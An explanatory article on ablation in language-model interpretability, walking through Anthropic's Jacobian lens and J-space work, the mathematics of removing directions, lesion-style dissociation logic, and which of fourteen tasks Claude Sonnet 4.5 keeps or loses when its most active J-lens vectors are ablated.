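# Which capabilities survive when a language model's bottleneck representations are ablated

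## What does ablating a representation show about a capability?

Ablation is a way to find out what the parts of a system do. A researcher removes or neutralises one part and records which tasks the system now fails. Neurologists have long reasoned this way from brain injuries. Researchers who study the internals of large language models can do it on purpose and with much finer control, since they can delete a chosen part during one computation and then put it back.

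In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ablated the J-space, a small set of internal patterns that each correspond to a word. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude without these patterns still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions roughly as well as before, while its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. Whether this shows that the model reasons in the deleted patterns depends on what the researchers removed, what they put in its place, how they scored the result and which other ablations they compared it with.

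### The parts of a transformer

Claude, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it scores every token that might come next. It computes these scores through a stack of layers. Each position has a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's announcement, compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single fixed matrix can turn it into next-token scores.

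Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads carry information between positions, so the residual stream at one token can include, for example, a name from two sentences earlier. MLP blocks work on one position at a time, passing its vector through thousands of simple units called neurons. Heads and MLP blocks all write their output to the same residual stream, where any later part can read it.

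Much of this research assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its residual stream, which has several thousand dimensions. The further the residual stream vector extends along the "Spanish" direction, the more strongly the model represents Spanish at that position. To find such directions, Anthropic's researchers asked the model to talk about a concept and recorded the residual stream just before it answered. They then subtracted the average of the same recordings for 100 other concepts, which left the part specific to that concept.

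More than one head or neuron usually contributes to a direction. Ablating a head removes only that head's output, while ablating a direction removes everything earlier components have added along it but leaves those components intact.

### Removing a direction

Let h be the residual stream at some position and v a direction of length one. The dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. To ablate the direction, the researcher subtracts that much of it:

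h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2, and removing the component along v gives h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with v is zero, and the part of h at right angles to v has not changed. A later layer that uses only the component along v therefore receives zero for every input. Researchers often describe the size of the removed component by its share of variance, which is roughly its share of the vector's squared length. That share is 4/5 here, but in a real model one direction normally accounts for a tiny fraction.

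Zero is still a value, though, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing makes it a neutral one for the model. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the part's average output over a reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the output the part gave on some other input, drawn at random.

The projection formula zero-ablates one coordinate. Adding back v times the average of h·v would make it a mean ablation.

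The choice of replacement value matters because an ablation can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the part carried about the input. Spoofing is the effect of the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one, or may conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce a state that never arose in training. Ablating a part irrelevant to the task can still do damage by spoofing because, as *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains, all the parts share one residual stream, so an odd value from an irrelevant part can disrupt a later part that the task needs.

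To separate the effect of deleting a component from the effect of the value that replaces it, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2-small, an old and small model, on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". For the median head or MLP block, the damage under the best constant was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. Nearly nine tenths of the typical zero-ablation effect therefore came from the inserted zeros. By this measure, a badly chosen replacement makes a component look more important than it is, so this check matters more when a task fails after an ablation than when it survives.

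*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six design choices for an ablation, including the replacement value, which token positions to alter, and whether to ablate the chosen parts or everything except them.

### What makes a representation a bottleneck

A bottleneck representation is a small share of a model's internal activity that many different computations depend on. To show that a representation fits this definition, a researcher needs separate evidence that it is small, that it is needed, and that many parts of the model read it. Measuring variance shows its size, and ablating it tests whether it is needed. To show that many parts use it, the researcher can count from the weights how many are set up to read from or write to it, or can change it once and see whether the model's behavior changes on several different tasks.

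A representation can be small, necessary for a capability, or read by many parts of the model without being all three. A direction that tracks whether a bracket is still open might be tiny and indispensable, yet feed a single computation. Many parts might read a summary of the topic even though the model could work without it, because the same information is available elsewhere. The residual stream as a whole is necessary and read by everything, but it is not small. Anthropic offers evidence that the J-space has all three properties: it accounts for less than a tenth of internal activity, multi-step reasoning collapses without it, and in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to its patterns as to ordinary ones.

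### Scoring what is left

A capability profile is a model's scores on a fixed set of tasks before and after an ablation. Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, because blind guessing earns 25% on a four-option test and close to nothing when the model has to produce an author's name. The retained share corrects for this:

r = (ablated score − chance) / (intact score − chance)

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 76%, the retained share is (76 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 51/55, or 93%, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. The plain ratio, 76/80, is 95%, so correcting for guessing makes little difference here. The correction matters much more when accuracy is close to 25%. A model that has lost the ability and guesses still scores 25%, which is 31% of its original accuracy by the plain ratio but a retained share of zero.

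If the intact model barely beats chance, small changes in accuracy change r a lot. On the same test, a fall from 30% to 28% gives an r of 3/5, or 60%. The measure can also exceed 100%, when an ablation happens to help, or go below zero. Graded summaries and poems have no obvious chance level, so someone has to choose a floor.

### One dissociation or two

The reasoning from damage to function comes from the study of patients with brain lesions. An invented example shows how it works, with two tasks on which guessing earns nothing:

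| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 90 |
| After the first ablation | 88 | 20 |
| After the second ablation | 25 | 86 |

Suppose a researcher has run only the first ablation, and task B has collapsed while task A has barely changed. This result, called a single dissociation, does not show that the two tasks rely on different machinery, because B may simply be harder. If both tasks draw on one shared resource and B needs more of it, any damage will show up in B first. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosophical study of lesion reasoning, repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. That difference alone would not justify inferring that there are separate reading systems for common and rare words.

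The equal starting scores of 90 do little to make the drops on tasks A and B comparable, because A might be able to lose much of its underlying capacity before its score falls, while B might not be able to lose any. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes how performance on a well-practised task can stay near its ceiling until a large part of the underlying capacity is gone, and then drop sharply.

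The second ablation rules this explanation out. It ruins A and leaves B nearly intact, which could not happen if B were merely the more fragile of two tasks that depend on one resource. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this combined pattern a double dissociation in 1955. If both scores depended on a single resource, and neither rose when the resource shrank, then A's higher score after the first ablation (88 against 25) would mean that the first left more of the resource than the second. B's higher score after the second ablation (86 against 20) would mean the opposite, so the scores cannot both depend on a single resource in this way. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove more generally, for measures of visual awareness, that two measures that move in opposite directions cannot both depend monotonically on the same source.

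The comparison has to run down the columns of the table, one task at a time. Loss of a single resource can look like a double dissociation when two tasks respond to that loss along differently shaped curves. Bates and colleagues imagine one patient who has lost 25% of some capacity and another who has lost 70%. The first does better on one task than on a second, and the other patient shows the reverse, but the more damaged patient does not beat the less damaged one on either task. Davies therefore treats the same-task comparison as the crucial one.

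Even a proper double dissociation does not prove that two tasks use different components. Both tasks might use the same two components, with A relying more on one and B on the other. Partial damage to each component would then produce the table above. Davies holds that such arguments work by inference to the best explanation, as most of science does.

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they picked out the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model. Then they gave the model a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from a slightly altered problem with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an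 average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

Language and formal reasoning tasks lost far more accuracy when the ablated neurons came from other tasks in the same domain than when they came from other domains. The losses were 20.4 points against 0.4 for language and 32.0 against 1.9 for formal reasoning. For social reasoning they were 7.9 and 3.7, a difference that was not statistically significant. The size of the effects also depended heavily on what replaced the neurons' values. In one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the within-domain loss for formal reasoning was 32.9 points with values from the altered problem, 8.0 with mean ablation and 6.2 with zero ablation. Values from the altered problem push the model towards a particular wrong answer, so the larger figure includes more than the effect of removing the neurons' contribution. The contrast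 between domains appeared with all three methods.

Anthropic's headline result, taken by itself, has only the first ablation's row: one kind of ablation that spares some tasks and ruins others.

### Needed for, sufficient for, stored in

An ablation directly tests whether a part is needed for a task, meaning that the score falls when the part is removed. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* stresses this advantage of lesions over correlation, since a part may be active during a task without contributing to it. Many parts are not needed, at least individually. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts a 2019 experiment in which Michel and colleagues removed the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model, one at a time and found that removing most of them made very little difference.

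A part is sufficient for a task if the model can do the task with that part alone, so the test is to keep it and ablate everything else. This test can give a very different result from removing the part. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes components whose removal quickly broke a model's prediction, with zero, mean and resample ablation agreeing to within seven points. When the experimenters kept only those components, the prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation and in 3% under resampling. Even the 33% overstates how sufficient the components are, because zeroing everything else also removes the components that had been pushing against the right answer.

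Sufficiency can also be tested across tasks, by checking whether the set of model parts that carries out one task, known as its circuit, can perform another. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) used this test and found some separation between grammar-like tasks and tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. Counting the parts that circuits shared did not show the same separation.

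Part of a model stores information if someone could recover the information from it, but this doesn't imply that a capability needs that part or that the part is sufficient for it. Anthropic's analogy is a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment that split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space component, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped one component of that item's representation for another item's. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%. Most of what the model stored about the item therefore had little direct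 influence on what it named.

When the model read Spanish prose, the J-space pattern for "Spanish" was present whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. After researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "French", the model named the language as French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A wrong answer after this kind of intervention is therefore poor evidence that the model no longer has the information.

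## How are bottleneck representations found and removed?

Anthropic's researchers had to find the directions in the residual stream for "Spanish" and "French" before they could replace one word's pattern with the other's. They used a method they named the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every token in the model's vocabulary and every layer, the J-lens gives the direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

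### The Jacobian lens

The method starts from the effect of a very small change to one number in the residual stream vector h at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at later positions. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to its size, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix can describe it. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h.

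The J-lens is an average of many such matrices:

J_l = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t]

The average, E, runs over the positions t where the change begins, every position t′ from t onward where its effect could appear, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data. This gives one square matrix per layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier. Even ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to find hidden intermediate steps better than two older methods, the logit lens and the tuned lens.

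To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_l, which stands in for all the remaining layers, and then apply the model's own final steps:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U is the model's fixed matrix for scoring tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a list of words. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

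Each row of the product W_U J_l is one token's J-lens vector at layer l. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the activation.

On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes a concept's general tendency to be put into words with how the concept is used in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts separates the two. In the example about webs, strengthening "spider" raises the score of "8" because the model is about to convert the animal into its number of legs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small change along one direction raises the score of "spider" by about 0.8 on this prompt and a hundred others, but raises the score of "8" by 1.2 on this prompt only. After averaging, the effect on "spider" is still about 0.8 and the effect on "8" is about 0.01, so the method associates the direction with "spider".

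In one experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought into its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the residual stream throughout the user's message. The model named lightning only when it reached the point in its reply where it reported the injected thought, so adding the vector does not simply force the model to say the word. The model reported the injected concept in most trials.

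The logit lens leaves out J_l and applies the model's final steps directly to an intermediate activation. This works well in late layers but often gives gibberish in earlier ones, where the model represents the same concepts along different directions. The tuned lens instead trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output, so it tends to return the eventual answer and miss the intermediate steps.

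*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the J-lens with the logit lens on Gemma, a small open model with 34 layers. After the words "the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

Much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, explains why with the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before it has read the word "sport". "Basketball" is an unlikely next word there, but quite a likely one a little later. The review notes that versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's numerical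 comparisons.

### Why the J-space is not a subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can together span the whole residual stream. If the J-space were defined as all combinations of these vectors, it would include every possible activation.

The researchers therefore allow only a few vectors in each combination, usually no more than 25, and allow adding vectors but not subtracting them. The J-space is the set of activations that these combinations can produce or, mathematically, the set of sparse nonnegative combinations of J-lens vectors.

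A linear subspace always contains the sums and negatives of its members, but the J-space does not. Suppose there are three J-lens vectors, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a combination may use at most two, without subtraction. Then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are both in the J-space, but their sum, (1, 2, 1), is not, because it needs all three vectors. The vector (−1, 0, 0) is not in the J-space either, because it would require subtraction. This J-space consists of three flat wedges, one for each pair of vectors, that meet along their edges. Each wedge is a cone, so the J-space is a union of cones.

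The J-space is therefore not strictly a subspace, so a researcher can't remove it from every activation with a single fixed projection. Projecting out all the J-lens vectors at once would leave nothing. The researcher has to identify the few vectors that are active at each position and layer, and remove those.

The researchers split an activation into two parts by finding the point in the J-space closest to the activation. They approximate this point with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up a combination of J-lens vectors step by step. The result is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is its non-J-space component. Because the J-lens vectors overlap, several combinations may fit an activation about equally well.

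### How small it is, and where

*J-Space* estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by adding vectors to the combination until the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 through the middle of the model. That many J-lens vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. *J-Space* notes that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information, so the 10% figure does not measure how much of the model's knowledge the J-space holds.

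A set of 25 vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since several vectors can contribute to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared near the top of the J-lens list at any one position across all layers in the middle band, and only one or two appeared there at a single layer. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words in the list appeared after the model had read only the first few. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category through many related vectors rather than remembering 80 items.

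The J-space has this kind of content only in the workspace layers, which run from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, J-lens lists are mostly noise, and in later layers they mostly contain the next token. Within the workspace layers, the same word often stays at the top of the list across neighboring positions.

These boundaries could be a product of the J-lens itself, which might fail in early layers even if the model had already formed concepts there. The researchers looked for the starting point without the lens. They fed the model sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", filling the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors. In early layers, the residual stream changed gradually as they varied the blend. From about 38% of the depth, it stayed close to its value for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. So the model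 does change at that depth, although earlier layers might still hold concepts that the J-lens cannot detect.

### Which parts respond to it

A bottleneck also has to serve many different computations. One way to look for this is to measure how strongly the next MLP block responds to a direction. The researchers gave the block a unit vector in that direction, measured the length of its output, and divided by the median length for random directions to get a ratio they call the MLP gain. For J-lens vectors, the gain was close to 1 before the workspace layers, rose to roughly 10 within them, and fell again near the end. For the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write to, it stayed close to 1 throughout.

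The gain measures a block's response to a single direction, but a real activation contains many other directions that could change the response. A large gain might also come from a few very sensitive neurons, so it doesn't show by itself that many parts of the model use the J-space. A separate comparison of weights gives better evidence of such widespread use. For each neuron, the researchers looked for the closest match to its weights in a pool of J-lens vectors and an equal number of directions taken from neurons in adjacent layers. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the workspace layers and 60–65% within them. Some attention heads also specialise in carrying J-space content from one position to another.

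The J-lens vectors probably only approximate the directions the model uses. The researchers repeated the gain measurement with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break activations into a large set of recurring directions. The features most closely aligned with a few J-lens vectors had the highest gain, and in the early workspace layers their gain was higher than that of the J-lens vectors.

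### Testing the two parts of a concept separately

Strong connections show that the model could use the J-space for reasoning. To test whether it does, the researchers used two-hop prompts, which require the model to infer something unstated and then answer a question about it. In the prompt about webs, the model has to infer "spider". When the researchers swapped the J-lens component for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6" instead of "8".

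The swap could have produced this result by changing the answer directly, if the vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8". In that case, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should work at the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has worked out the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls this evidence convincing overall, but reports that the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B.

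The J-lens selects directions for their effect on what the model says, so experiments that use only J-lens vectors cannot show whether other representations of the same concept matter just as much. The researchers therefore built a direction for each intermediate without the lens, called a probe. For example, to build the probe for China, they averaged the residual stream over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates in the experiment.

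They split each probe into a J-space component, made of 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the probe's variance. On 90 two-hop prompts, they then swapped one intermediate for another, using one part of the probe at a time:

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit the new intermediate |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
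| The J-space component of the probes | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The J-space component changed more than twice as many answers as the remainder, though it accounted for far less of the variance. The last row of the table gives the result of a test of why the remainder had any effect. Later layers might detect "France" in the altered remainder and write it into the J-space, where the rest of the computation would read it. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the J-space coordinates fixed, most of the effect disappeared, so the remainder influenced the answer mainly through the J-space.

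This is good evidence that the J-space is a bottleneck for these prompts. But when the researchers swap only the remainder, the J-space can still represent the original concept. The 6% figure therefore shows that the J-space usually determines the output when the two parts conflict, but not what the remainder could do without a competing concept in the J-space. An ablation comes closer to testing that.

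### The ablation

A swap changes one chosen concept, so the researcher has to know in advance which concept a task requires. The ablation needs no such knowledge, which means that the researchers could apply it to any text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a procedure that works as follows:

1. Run the model normally and note the ten tokens with the highest output scores.
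2. Run it again on the same text. At every position, in each layer of a chosen band, find the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors.
3. Set the residual stream's projection onto each of these vectors to zero, but spare any vector whose token was among the ten from the normal run.
4. Let the computation continue from the altered residual stream.

Step 3 exempts likely outputs because J-lens vectors also help the model produce words. If the ablation deleted the vector for "8" in the prompt about webs, the model might work out the right answer and still be unable to give it. The exemption therefore makes a wrong answer better evidence that the reasoning failed. But it also protects an intermediate concept whenever its word is a likely output, so some of the content the ablation is meant to remove can survive.

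The researchers used light, medium and heavy ablations. All three delete up to ten vectors at a time and differ only in the range of layers they cover. The range matters because a later layer can rebuild a concept deleted earlier, and an ablation that also covers the later layer can delete it again. The heavy version caused the near-total loss of multi-step reasoning.

A wider ablation is also more likely to cause general damage. When the researchers studied how the model describes experiences, they ablated only layers between 38% and 54% of the model's depth, because deleting more vectors or using later layers tended to make the answers incoherent.

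The procedure removes only part of the J-space, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as "deleting the J-space entirely". It deletes at most ten vectors per position in each layer, while about 25 are typically active. It also leaves most of the non-J-space representation in place, which held 85–90% of the variance for an intermediate concept in the probe experiment. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* warns that J-lens vectors contain errors, so ablating them will remove only a fraction of a concept and may also disturb something unrelated.

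Ablation is especially likely to miss concepts that take more than one token to write. "Photosynthesis" has no J-lens vector and appears in the list only as the fragment "phot". In another test, the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" didn't change the answer. The researchers then built directions for the whole names by averaging activations from passages in which each name was about to appear, and using these changed the answer from "Russian" to "German".

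A task may survive the ablation because the procedure missed J-space content that the task depends on, or it may fail through spoofing because the ablation put the residual stream into an unusual state.

### Overlapping vectors

How unusual that state is depends partly on how the researchers handle overlap between directions. The projection formula for removing one direction does not cover removing ten that are not at right angles to each other. J-lens vectors often overlap because related words and different forms of the same word tend to have similar vectors, and several of these similar vectors may be among the ten most active.

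When two vectors are not orthogonal, removing them one after the other can restore a component along the first. Let the residual stream be h = (3, 4, 5), and let the vectors to remove be v₁ = (1, 0, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. Removing v₁ first gives (0, 4, 5). The dot product of this with v₂ is 3.2, so removing v₂ subtracts 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.92, 2.56, 0) and leaves (−1.92, 1.44, 5), which has a component of −1.92 along v₁.

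The component along v₂ is now zero, but the component along v₁ has changed from zero to −1.92, because subtracting v₂ also subtracted part of v₁. The model would then receive a negative amount of the first concept instead of none.

The alternative is to remove the span of the two vectors, meaning everything that any combination of them can produce. Here the span is the whole plane of the first two coordinates, so removing it leaves (0, 0, 5), with nothing along either vector. Two other procedures would also fit a loose description of "removing both directions":

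| Procedure | Result | Left along v₁ | Left along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove v₁, then v₂ | (−1.92, 1.44, 5) | −1.92 | 0 |
| Remove v₂, then v₁ | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Measure both projections on the original h, then subtract both | (−3, 0, 5) | −3 | −1.8 |
| Remove the span | (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 0 |

Removing v₂ first gives the same result as removing the span only because the first two coordinates of this h happen to point along v₂. In general, when overlapping vectors are removed one after another, the result depends on the order, and part of h's component in the span remains. Computing both projections from the original h and then subtracting them is worse in this example, because it subtracts the shared part twice and reverses the sign of both components.

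Removing the span has its own drawback. If two vectors are nearly identical, their span includes the direction of the slight difference between them, which may have little to do with either word. The ablation then deletes whatever the residual stream holds along that direction.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not specify which procedure the researchers used. It describes the ablation as zeroing the projection "onto each" of the top ten vectors. This could mean removing the projections one at a time, or it could mean leaving no component along any of the vectors, which removing their span guarantees. The paper does correct for overlap between vectors elsewhere. Its swaps use a pseudoinverse, which accounts for the angle between the two vectors, and its formal definition of the J-space component projects onto a span. The documentation for *jacobian-lens*,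 the code Anthropic released with the paper, explains how to compute, apply and display the lens, but gives no instructions for the ablation.

The researchers also ran a control that ablated random directions over the medium range of layers. This control can't measure how much the overlap between vectors matters, because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so all four procedures in the table would give nearly the same result. A direct test would ablate the same J-lens vectors in two ways, one vector at a time and their whole span at once, and compare the scores on each task.

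## Which tasks survive the ablation, and which fail?

Anthropic's researchers ran the ablation on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with a positive control, a task the model should fail if the ablation works, using 50 two-hop prompts like the one about the animal that spins webs. The intact model answered almost all of them correctly. The ablation lowered its accuracy considerably, and the heavy version brought it close to zero.

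On the same set, swapping the hidden intermediates had already changed 70% of Sonnet 4.5's answers to match the new concept. The collapse under ablation confirms that the procedure removes concepts the model needs, but an ablation that damaged every capability would cause the same collapse.

### Ordinary text

To check for general damage, the researchers ran the ablated model on documents resembling its pretraining data and compared its most likely next token at each position with the intact model's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the ablation left most ordinary text prediction intact and that, at most positions, it disturbed predictions far less than it did on the two-hop prompts.

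The exemption for likely next tokens can't explain why the model does so much better on ordinary text than on two-hop prompts. The exemption also covers the answers to the two-hop prompts, and the model still fails to produce them.

A more serious limitation is that this measure counts every position equally. Many tokens in English prose are easy to predict from the few words before them, such as the second half of a long name or the "of" in "in front of". A model could lose an important capability and still agree with its intact version at nearly every position, so the positions where the prediction changed are more informative than the average agreement.

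The researchers give four examples of such changes. In one, the text contains a species name, and the intact model's next word depends on the nationality of the botanist behind the name. In another, the text mentions an imaging technique that could belong to medical diagnosis or physics, and the right continuation depends on which the document is about. The other two depend on the topic of a clinical paper and the historical setting of a quoted speech.

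In each case the intact model had formed a description of the context that the text did not state, and the deleted J-lens vectors often corresponded to words for that description. The ablated model remained fluent, but its next word, though plausible, suited a typical document better than the one it was given. Someone who read only its output might not notice a problem.

The researchers chose these four passages to illustrate what a disruption can look like, so the passages don't show what share of disruptions take this form.

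### The fourteen tasks

The researchers then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Some are published benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers wrote the sentiment, analogy, odd-one-out, cipher, translation and sonnet tasks themselves. They expressed each score relative to intact Sonnet 4.5's. For comparison, they tested intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same year.

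| Task | What the model has to do | Effect of the ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick one of four answers to an exam question | Little or none |
| Odd-one-out | Pick the item that does not belong with the others | Little or none |
| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage and copy it | Little or none |
| Sentiment classification | Judge the attitude a text expresses | Little or none |
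| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Little or none |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question without a list of options | Falls well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Infer something unstated and answer a question about it | Falls well below Haiku 4.5, to near zero |
| Analogy completion | Work out how two things are related and apply the relation to a third | Falls well below Haiku 4.5 |
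| Caesar cipher | Recover a text in which every letter has moved a fixed distance along the alphabet | Falls well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarization | Restate the main content of a text briefly | Falls well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Express a text in another language | Falls well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnet writing | Write a poem with a fixed length and rhyme scheme | Falls well below Haiku 4.5 |
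| GSM8K, answered directly | Solve a school mathematics problem and give only the answer | Much larger loss than with written reasoning |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning | Solve the same problem, writing out the steps first | Much smaller loss than when answered directly |

Scores on the first five tasks stayed at or near those of the intact model, even under the heavy ablation. The researchers compared raw scores without subtracting the score expected from guessing, but this hardly matters for these tasks, because a model that had started guessing on MMLU would have scored much lower.

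The comparison with Haiku 4.5 is useful for summaries and sonnets, where there is no score expected from guessing to compare against. Without its most active J-lens vectors, Sonnet 4.5 writes worse sonnets than the much smaller Haiku 4.5. But the comparison doesn't show how much of Sonnet 4.5's original ability is left. A modest loss would put it below Haiku 4.5 on a task where the two intact models score almost equally, but it would take a large loss on a task where Haiku 4.5 is much weaker.

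Other experiments suggest why some of the failed tasks need the J-space. To write a rhyming poem, a model has to choose a rhyme before it reaches the end of the line. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" and found "fight" in the J-lens list at the start of the next line, several words before the model wrote it. When they swapped "fight" for "light", the ending changed from "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. An ablation that keeps deleting the planned rhyme would leave the model to choose the words leading up to it without that plan.

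For translation, the evidence comes from a transcoder, a network that approximates an MLP block using many units, only a few of which are active at once. One unit responds when the concept of water, which the J-lens reads as "water", "água" and similar words in other languages, occurs together with common French words such as "avec". Its output promotes "eau", the French word for water. The researchers found similar units for "love" and "game". If Sonnet 4.5 translates largely through units like these, then deleting the word-linked representation of water would remove the input they need to produce the translation. But the three units are hand-picked examples, and nobody has measured how much of the model's translation depends on them.

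### Mathematics with and without written steps

The two versions of GSM8K make the cleanest comparison in the set because they use the same problems, so neither the facts involved nor the difficulty of the math can account for the different results. According to the researchers, a model that writes out its steps doesn't have to hold the intermediate results in the J-space, since it can read them back from its own text.

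Their study of a single sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, shows how this might work. In Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, the J-lens list showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later and later layers, following the order of the calculation. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping 21 or 42 for another number changed the answer to match. Swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model did the first addition outside the J-space and placed only the result there.

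If the same is true of word problems, the J-space matters mainly for passing a result from one operation to the next. A model that writes "4 + 17 = 21" can read the result from the text, so it may be able to carry out the next operation with its J-space suppressed.

The exemption for likely next tokens complicates this account, because it may explain some of the advantage of written reasoning. When the model is about to write "21", that number is among its most likely outputs, so the ablation spares it. When the model has to give the final answer immediately, 21 is an unlikely output and the ablation can delete it. However, a written solution also gives the ablation many more tokens to disrupt, and one wrong number early on can make the rest of the solution wrong, so it is more impressive that written reasoning held up so much better.

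### What "automatic versus reasoning" leaves unexplained

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the work, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourteen-task result as a selective loss of flexible reasoning that leaves most basic capacities in place. This description fits sentiment classification and two-hop prompts well, but several of the other tasks less well.

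The clearest difficulty is that MMLU survives and TriviaQA fails, although both rely heavily on facts the model has stored. The researchers say that a model can solve the surviving tasks by shallow classification, comparison or "factual recall", and that the failing tasks require "recall or free-form generation grounded in inferred content", so recall appears in both groups. Anthropic also lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that do not involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the TriviaQA result.

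The researchers' account could still hold if many TriviaQA questions are really two-hop prompts. A question might describe a person by birthplace and profession and then ask for the title of a book, so the model has to identify the person first. Scoring the one-step questions separately would test this idea. If the ablated model still answered those correctly, the researchers' account would be much more plausible.

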